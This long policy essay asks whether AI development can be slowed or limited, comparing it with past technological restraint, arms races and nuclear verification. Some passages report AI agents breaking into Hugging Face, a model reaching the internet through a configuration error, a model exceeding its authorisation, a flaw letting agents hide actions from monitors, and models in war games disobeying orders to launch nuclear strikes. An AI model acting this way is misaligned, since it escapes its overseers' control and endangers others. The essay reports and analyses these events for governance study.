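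According to Verfassungsblog, these cases show that experts at the time often treated a technology as inevitable when it was not. Maas also thinks that hindsight misleads us about why states give up promising weapons. When the reason was risk, cost or politics, later observers tend to assume that the weapon could never have worked. He does not claim that slowing AI would be wise or easy, and he thinks that several conditions that helped restrain technologies in the past, such as public aversion and a long wait before any profit, are weaker for AI.

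The list is a good answer to anyone who can think of only one case of restraint. It cannot show how often restraint happens, because Maas searched for restraint and did not search as hard for technologies that people built. Adding all 160 cases to the sceptic's 22 would give an implausible 88% chance of restraint.

Some entries are also bad examples. Maas includes the Tokugawa shoguns' supposed 250-year ban on firearms, which historians of Japan have largely discredited. He also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States did put needles into orbit in 1963, and the idea lapsed mainly because communications satellites worked better.

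The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is narrower. It includes a case only if somebody had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on them. This rule is meant to isolate cases in which ethics or danger to others overcame self-interest.

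Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake.

| Technology | Who held back | Value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | International bodies, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
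| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Human challenge trials for covid vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, at a cost of perhaps $1–10 billion a year. Critics say nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition has prevented small experiments that might show whether it is. Research had been so unpopular that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in the two years after the taboo on discussing it broke in 2006.

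In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Nuclear power shows how limiting a technology's use can hold back its development. At first, each doubling of the world's capacity cut the cost of building more by a fairly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and the plants stayed expensive.

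AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable regulation backs them up. The biggest weakness it identifies in the evidence is that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead. For example, an earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more from it. The potential gain in these cases might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. If so, the cases only partly satisfy the project's own rule.

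None of the three cases involves a rival who gains a military advantage. Italy can ban nuclear power, for example, without giving France one. The inclusion rule also leaves out restraint that comes from fear for oneself. The armies that did not use gas in Europe after 1939 largely feared retaliation with gas, so they would not qualify. Yet a slowdown in AI might well depend on the same motive. AI Impacts lists weapons "in some countries and at some times" as plausible cases, but it has not investigated them.

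### Were they just bad technologies?

The obvious objection to lists like Maas's is that many of the technologies failed because they were inferior. He reports that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the early 1900s, and lost it because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One reader of his essay found this deeply implausible, arguing that batteries could not compete with petrol engines until very recently.

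Another reader replied that culture and technology were too entangled to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and did not need hand-cranking. If people had cared more about pollution, more money might have gone into batteries and improved the cars. The sceptical reader answered that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and that ideas about masculinity could not have had so large an effect.

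The sceptic has the stronger argument. Electric starters, which spread from 1912, removed the need to crank petrol cars by hand, and mass production made those cars much cheaper, so electric cars compared badly on both range and price. The electric car is also a poor example of restraint because nobody decided to hold it back.

The objection has a limit, because a technology can stay bad for lack of work on it. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, attracted little money for decades while researchers and chip designers favoured other approaches. An observer in 1990 could have called them a failed technology and been right about every system then running. As with weapons, a count should classify a technology by what people thought of it when they gave it up, not by its later reputation.

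*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that people may deliberately slow AI, and points out that Mesoamerican civilisations never adopted the wheel and that China never adopted a phonetic alphabet. But Mesoamericans did put wheels on small clay figures, and they had no draft animals to pull a cart. These cases show that a society can do without something others find indispensable, but not that anyone resisted a temptation to use it.

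In *No True Scotland*, Maas later defended the use of such distant societies. He worries that people who think technology follows a fixed path dismiss every exception by saying it did not come from a truly technological civilisation. He considers several ways to draw that line, including monuments, lasting art, resilience, and contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds none satisfactory. For example, historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they cannot agree on which earlier technologies contributed to it. He would admit premodern societies as evidence and decide separately how much weight each case deserves.

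He also warns that the surviving evidence is skewed. We remember Rome partly because it built in stone. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were, by his account, at least 400 feet tall, but lightning repeatedly set them on fire until nothing was left.

This rule is sensible for finding out what is possible, because anyone who claims that no society ever turns down a useful technology has to answer every counterexample, however remote. It is much less helpful for estimating how often restraint happens, because that depends on how the cases are weighted, which Maas leaves for later. Nor does it justify counting the electric car, since nobody disputes that America in 1910 was a technological civilisation.

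### What a better dataset would record

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of AI projects, uses a stricter method. It searched a public repository of AI incidents for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawn", and excluded cases in which the developer had only updated a system or later brought it back. It recorded when and why developers stopped the remaining projects. Because an incident repository mostly contains projects that caused public trouble, the study also surveyed practitioners, who may know of projects that ended quietly.

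A dataset of weapons could work the same way, with one row for each decision by a state or group of states. Two cases show what each row would need to contain.

| What to record | Swedish nuclear weapons | American electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The government | Nobody, buyers chose separately |
| Ability to build | Probably within several years | Already in production |
| Rival | Soviet Union, which had the bomb | Petrol car makers |
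| Value in the eyes of people at the time | High to commanders, disputed by ministers | Falling as petrol cars improved |
| Stage of restraint | Building | None |
| Main reasons | Cost, American reassurance, public opposition | Range and price |
| Duration | Since 1968 | Does not apply |
| Linked cases | Non-Proliferation Treaty, American reactor sales | Cheap petrol, electric starters |

The first line would exclude the electric car. Sweden would stay in, with enough detail to let a researcher compare it only with other states that had a nuclear-armed rival. Each row should also record what the state built instead and how good the evidence is for its motives. Two people should code each case separately and publish their disagreements, because the coding depends so much on judgement.

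The most important improvement would be to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. For example, a researcher could take every weapon in the American and Soviet research plans for 1955 and follow each one until it was fielded or abandoned. That list would include the famous missiles, the forgotten failures and the weapons officials gave up for other reasons, in roughly their true proportions. The Soviet half would be difficult to trace because many of the records remain closed. Even a long list would cover only one rivalry between two superpowers.

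## Whether competition forces machine learning into use

The same machine learning model can write code for a bank or help an air force choose targets. That makes it harder to say what rivals would be racing to build, and it means a government may want the technology for reasons unrelated to a rival.

### Does "arms race" fit?

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the review of 44 attempts at arms control, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He defined an arms race as rivals raising military spending faster than they normally would, and the Pentagon was then spending roughly $5 billion a year on AI research, less than 1% of its budget. He still thought the competition dangerous because, even without much extra spending, an armed force might field a system before testing it properly for fear that a rival would field one first.

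His figure is old and leaves out the private money that pays for most AI. His other objection, that AI is not a weapon, has held up better. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy can use it and it keeps improving. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied the military effects of an earlier general-purpose technology, electricity, and argue that such technologies change armed forces broadly but slowly, and often indirectly. Electric motors drove submarines under water, for example, but electricity also made factories more productive, which helped a country make every other kind of weapon. The armed forces that gained most had a strong electrical industry at home.

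If AI follows this pattern, rivalry pushes a state more towards building a large AI industry than towards any one AI weapon. A short delay to a particular weapon would then do the state little harm, but a limit on civilian AI would do more, which would make it harder to slow AI as a whole.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is not a specific weapon, but accept that it could include an arms race in military uses. She still defends the nuclear comparison, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. One model in her review combines an arms race with a race for patents. In that model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase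 the risk by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between about five companies and the other between the United States and China. Writing in June, he thought only money and physical shortages constrained either race. He compares the companies to mafia families fighting over the drug trade and the two states to the nuclear superpowers around 1960. He concludes that Washington and Beijing should negotiate AI arms control, partly because less rivalry between them would give the companies less excuse for their own.

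He has good evidence that the American government thinks it is racing. The White House's stated national strategy is "to achieve global AI dominance". On 21 May President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to risk that lead. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

Ferguson offers less evidence about China. He cites an article in which China's security chief called for research into the risks of new technologies and protection for strategic assets, but much of the rest of his case is about what Xi Jinping might reasonably fear. Huntington's definition of an arms race requires each side to respond to the other, and Ferguson mostly infers China's response. Arbel and Tokson (2026) warn in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that American talk of a race could bring about that response, because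 China would have reason to speed up if it believed there was a race.

"Arms race" therefore describes some military uses of machine learning fairly well, but it describes the companies poorly, since they mostly compete for customers, staff and investors. Their competition can still push a technology into use, though not necessarily in the way that naval competition did with dreadnoughts.

### Does a lead last?

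If the leader in AI gains control of everything, every competitor has to try to be first. A state or company that slows down loses much less if followers can catch up within a year.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies have no single winner. Electricity made Edison rich but did not give his descendants control of the world, and every developed country now has it. He says much the same about cars and computers. He treats nuclear weapons as an exception, because a country either had them or did not. He thinks AI is usually more like stealth bombers. When the United States built them, its rivals had slightly worse aircraft, and a country two years behind in AI would likewise have worse AI.

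The comparison is reassuring but partly circular, because a country that had missed out on electricity would hardly count as developed. Alexander also concedes that a small lead could decide a badly timed war.

Arbel and Tokson give more direct evidence that followers catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same thing. Followers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

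Some leads last for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten skill. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. AI depends on those chips as well as on ideas that leak, so a lead in computing power may outlast a lead in methods. Anthropic is counting on this, and in May it urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, largely by restricting China's access to chips.

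In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the winner would do with such a lead. If the United States built AI as capable as people a year before China did, China would know it was possible and start its own crash programme. The United States could then sabotage or bomb that programme, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. Branwen thinks that people who want to race should say which of these they intend and why a government would really do it.

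American history is a reason to take his question seriously. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own. Supporters of a race could answer that a year's lead in AI might be worth more than four years with a few dozen bombs, because AI might improve itself.

A simple model shows what self-improvement would change. Let x be the capability of a country's AI, and let it grow at the rate

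dx/dt = x^p

where p measures how strongly better AI speeds up the work of improving AI. The leader starts at 1, the follower starts at 0.8, and we measure time in years. The table shows how many times as capable as the follower the leader is.

| p | At the start | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (diminishing returns) | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
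| 1 (exponential growth) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 (faster than exponential) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 26 |

In all three rows the follower stays two and a half to three months behind. Self-improvement does not lengthen the lead in this model, but it can greatly increase the advantage the lead gives. With p = 2 the leader's capability becomes infinite after a year and the follower's does three months later, though this will not happen in any real system. A small lead is then decisive only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower cannot undo, so Branwen's question remains unanswered.

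Nobody knows the real value of p. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to slow any such process. They also say that exponential growth would make a lead durable, but in this model it only preserves the leader's proportional advantage, which grows only if progress is faster than exponential. Alexander allows for such a sudden takeoff, but he thinks the winner would have no time to correct the AI between versions and would probably lose control of it. In his view, people who think AI is an ordinary technology have no need to race, and people who expect a takeoff have the most reason to be careful.

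Even a very large lead might not let one nuclear power disarm another. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys and keep its weapons off computer networks. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its missiles might attack first. This would be a more dangerous mistake than the missile gap, which led the mistaken side only to build more weapons.

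### What armed forces have fielded

On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a strategy to create an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains". He has also said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not do what its users intend. He accepted in public that his forces would use less reliable systems because a rival might be quicker, which is very nearly the behaviour Scharre feared.

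The Pentagon had already fielded machine learning at scale. Maven, which the company Palantir built to help staff find and choose targets, had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations by May 2025. In the war against Iran in 2026, American forces used it together with Claude, and the Pentagon said they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's part in this. He adds that faster targeting used up scarce munitions quickly and did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed mostly with threats and a limited number of drones and mines.

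The war in Ukraine shows the pressure of competition more clearly. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both want drones that can finish an attack without that link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That July the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits by the end of the year, under a Pentagon contract. By May 2026, according to Arbel and Tokson, both sides were using drones that could identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

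The hit rates probably vary widely with the weather, the target and the pilot, and Auterion's figure was a promise. The direction is still clear, and the reason is jamming by the enemy, much as masks led armies to new gases in the First World War. But both armies also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which nobody can jam and which need no machine learning. Competition forced the armies to find an answer to jamming, and machine learning was one of two that worked.

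### What the companies did

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing a rule about restraint because of its rivals. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and, as Semafor reported, dropped the promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

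Later that year both Anthropic and its main competitor, OpenAI, did pause some of their work. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training while it improved its controls, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training and barred outsiders from running cyber tests on its models. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

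In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its abilities.

Each company took these steps unilaterally, and neither has published what they cost.

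| Step | Length | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, August | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Training time |
| Anthropic: riskier training and outside cyber tests, August | Several weeks | Training time and test results |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September | 11 days | Training time |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when reported | Sales from an October release |
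| Anthropic: pretraining, from November | At least six weeks | An earlier start on its next model |

The 11-day figure comes from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That was long enough for repairs but much too short for a rival to overtake OpenAI. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers also has selfish reasons to stop and fix it. The August and September pauses therefore show that competition does not rule out a short halt, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would give up something it badly wanted.

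GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI had built the model and planned to sell it. But OpenAI had released the model's predecessor only weeks before, so its customers still had a recent model to use.

Anthropic's delay is the closest to restraint at the building stage. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The company wanted to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better control how the model behaves. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. But smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week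 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

The delay does not seem to have alarmed investors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence, and the new versions of two leading models that the company released that month may also have lifted the price. Lotz notes that both companies admit slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

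Anthropic is doing less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. It is trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a leading model and using it for research to make the next one more capable, but it proposes that legislation require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. The gap may have several causes, since Anthropic calls its own version a first experiment, but we would expect it from a company that fears falling behind.

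### The argument over pacing

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out the case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

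Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Agreements between competitors to slow down raise legal problems, so he said some would need government support.

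*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Amodei calls this sort of imitation a "race to the top". It is a counterexample to the idea that competition only makes companies less careful. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become interested in it too. The evidence for this is mostly his own experience, and endorsing a slower pace is much easier than slowing down.

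In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The same concern kept inspectors out of biological laboratories. But the access evaluators did get was useful. In October two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

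Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everyone. The request is reasonable because, in the terms of Richardson's equations, the answer would help separate Anthropic's own reasons for building AI from its reaction to rivals.

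Others think pacing is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in late September, although he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies that same week. His refusal matters because the companies say they need government help to slow down together. Without it, each can only act alone, and a company that stops alone falls behind without stopping anyone else. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have called for legislation. Trump could veto whatever they pass.

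## Whether machine learning could be limited or withdrawn

If governments agreed to slow AI down, they would first have to decide what to limit. They could limit the training of the largest models, the weapons that machine learning controls, or a particular use, such as launching nuclear missiles. The table scores each option the same way as the seven weapons compared earlier.

| What to limit | Military value | Fear of retaliation | Ease of checking | Holders | Stigma |
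|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models | High, mostly indirect | Medium | Medium, if governments prepare | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Low |
| Autonomous weapons | High | High | Very low | Many | Medium |
| Letting AI launch nuclear weapons | Low | Medium | Very low | Nine states | High |

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so a limit on training would need few parties to agree. But fear of retaliation might not stop them from cheating. If China caught the United States cheating, it could resume training too, but by then it might be too far behind for that to matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a harsher threat that some researchers have proposed, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that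 tried to dominate the others through AI. Data centres are easy to hit. Mahmood (2026) reports in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Ukrainian drones damaged three belonging to the Russian company Yandex. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and a peacetime threat to attack a nuclear-armed state's data centres is harder to believe.

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, are much less likely to be limited or withdrawn. Often only software separates a drone that needs a pilot from one that does not, so an inspector could not know what a drone would run after the inspection. Armed forces also want these weapons badly. In September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

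Letting AI launch nuclear weapons would save a few minutes at most, and few leaders want to hand that decision to anyone else. The Soviet Union came closest to automating this decision in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one they built left the final decision to officers in a bunker. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although nobody can verify that this promise is kept, neither country has much reason to break it.

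The promise does not cover the advice those humans receive. The Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear command system to a wider network in which AI helps commanders interpret incoming data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cites experiments in which language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 experiment tended to escalate, and in 2025 some newer models disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes. A model in a game may behave quite differently from one advising a real staff. Still, even with full control over the launch, a president with ten minutes to decide would find it hard to question a machine's warning.

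### Comparing chips with uranium

The hardest part of building a simple atomic bomb is getting the enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bombs use around 90%. Nuclear inspectors therefore track uranium. People who want to limit AI training usually propose tracking chips, because nobody can count the other ingredients, data and methods.

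Advanced chips come from fewer places than enriched uranium. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium, while one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips. Mahmood puts China's own production of AI computing power at about 4% of America's. This bottleneck may not last, because American export controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that China has ordered few of the H200 chips the United States still lets it buy, and that he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

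A large data centre is also easier to find than a small enrichment plant. Centrifuges that make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a warehouse and need at most a few hundred kilowatts of electricity. The largest AI data centres use about a thousand times as much, and their cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company might also split a training run among several smaller sites.

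Chips should in principle be easier to account for than uranium. Uranium passes through an enrichment plant as a gas, and some always sticks to the pipes, so the plant's records never exactly match the amount measured. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, but companies have already sold millions of them without any international register. Mahmood says most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it smuggled in or uses remotely. Remote use has no equivalent in uranium enrichment. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese renting of chips in overseas data centres.

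Chips compare much less favourably with uranium on the quantity needed. The amount of uranium in a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it takes about 3,700 chips, and after six years about 140. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. Limits on training can therefore delay dangerous models, perhaps by several years, but they get harder to enforce over time.

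Inspecting chips could expose more confidential information than inspecting uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and 90% enrichment strongly suggests a weapons program. A chip looks the same whatever it has been computing, so the inspector needs to know something about the work. The chip's memory may hold customers' data or model weights worth billions of dollars.

### How much checking is enough?

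In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a company had used its chips. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The company would later give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would test whether the fingerprints matched it. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips.

Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips and its owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors pick n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 is about

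1 − 0.99^n

Checking 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching a violation. If the violation involves 10,000 chips, checking about 30 is enough. Big violations would therefore be fairly easy to catch if nobody could alter the fingerprints and every chip were on the list. Neither condition holds today. The owner would have the chips in its own building, with plenty of time and skilled engineers to tamper with them.

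Baker's study of nuclear verification, which builds on Shavit's idea, concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI training could be reduced to a level that governments managed with nuclear weapons. For example, companies may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost no more than those of the world's nuclear plants if the rules cover only large-scale training. Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they can expand it later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear plants.

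Daley's *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) is less hopeful. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from scientists. The two governments left underground tests, the hardest to check, out of that year's treaty.

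Daley thinks that solving one problem of AI verification can make another worse. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in the records they receive, but it would also help them work out secrets from the same records. Companies would then want to hand over less. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty at home could use to demand stricter inspections. Better inspection tools would therefore worsen the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman described.

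He examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. Both could keep building without taking each other by surprise. Such a deal makes sense if both expect their leads to be temporary. A country that expects one big lead to be decisive would not want to warn its rival, however good inspection became.

Baker asks whether inspections could work once governments want them, and Daley asks whether governments will want them, so they disagree less than they seem to. They disagree more seriously over secrecy, and that dispute depends on whether engineers can build Baker's privacy-preserving checks. Nuclear arms control has a precedent for such checks, in which neutron measurements distinguished two Soviet missiles without anyone opening them.

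*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* objects that AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers cannot yet examine a model and convince other experts that it will not do something harmful. This is a strong objection to any rule about what a model can do, such as stopping a training run when the model becomes too good at cyberattacks. A limit on how much computation a run may use is less vulnerable to it, because inspectors could check the limit without understanding the model. But such a limit is cruder, since it would stop harmless large models and permit dangerous small ones.

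The nuclear comparison may also overstate what international institutions achieved. According to an essay published in Russian in 2026 by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, much of the success credited to them came from American pressure and luck. The essay adds that private companies build AI and that no AI disaster has yet frightened the public as Hiroshima did. These are good points. Its claim that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI is true of data, methods and weights, but doubtful for large collections of chips.

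Wasil and colleagues drew five lessons for AI from their 2024 case studies of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements. An agreement needs strong verification, a balance between openness and secrecy, and rules that can change with the technology. It should also give powerful states extra influence without shutting out the rest, and benefit the states that join.

Changing the rules may be especially hard. A threshold for AI training might need an update every year, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which countries use to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Verification also doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was still complying with the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States withdrew in 2018, but the United States reimposed sanctions and Iran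 gradually stopped complying.

Much of this is a reason to start early. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, calls on governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices constrain them. For example, a chip sold this year without a way to record its use could still be running in 2031.

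### AI and biological weapons

James Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that it is unrealistic to expect a treaty against using AI to develop biological weapons. He thinks the leading powers must first see the same danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must then agree that they need to act, and keep the number of participants small. He thinks China expects to manage the risks without slowing down and might enter talks only to hold the United States back.

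He also points to the dual-use problem, which once led negotiators to consider restrictions even on breweries. He does not think AI changes the main reason states avoid biological weapons, which is that they are hard to use and may infect the attacker.

His view of China is now partly out of date, since China agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States less than four weeks after his article appeared, though a dialogue is far from a treaty. His history is also too reassuring. He writes that biological weapons have been used only in a salad bar and a subway car, which overlooks the many people Japan killed with germs in China.

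Nearly all states have already promised not to have biological weapons, and a government that does not want them loses nothing if AI companies refuse to help people make them. Much of the present worry is about small groups, which have no cities to retaliate against and may not care if they infect themselves. The superpowers had a similar shared interest in keeping the atomic bomb from other countries, and they cooperated on that in the middle of the Cold War.

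Lewis is therefore persuasive about a treaty that would send inspectors into laboratories, but less so about a narrow agreement on how companies test their models and when they may release them. Even a narrow agreement would have to deal with open models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

### What remains after a company withdraws a model

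The four measures of persistence apply to models as well as weapons. A model's stocks are the copies of its weights, and its capacity is the hardware that can train or run it.

| Measure | Closed model, after withdrawal | Open model, after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mostly survives | Survives |
| Stocks | The company's copies, and any stolen ones | An unknown number of copies |
| Capacity | Survives, free for other models | Survives |
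| Use | Stops, unless somebody stole the weights | Continues wherever people have the hardware |

A company can stop most use of a closed model in a day because customers reach it only through the company's servers. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users complained so much that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. OpenAI had newer models to offer, so the removals were more like replacing an old weapon than giving one up.

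The weights of a withdrawn model usually survive. Anthropic has promised to keep those of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists, so its retired models are in storage, like Russia's old tanks. A company could delete its weights, but outsiders would find it very hard to confirm that it had deleted every copy, because a new one can be made in a few minutes. Nobody could have made a spare sarin rocket that quickly before inspectors watched the United States destroy its last one.

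Withdrawing an open model achieves much less. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people had already passed copies on. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a wallet-sized drive.

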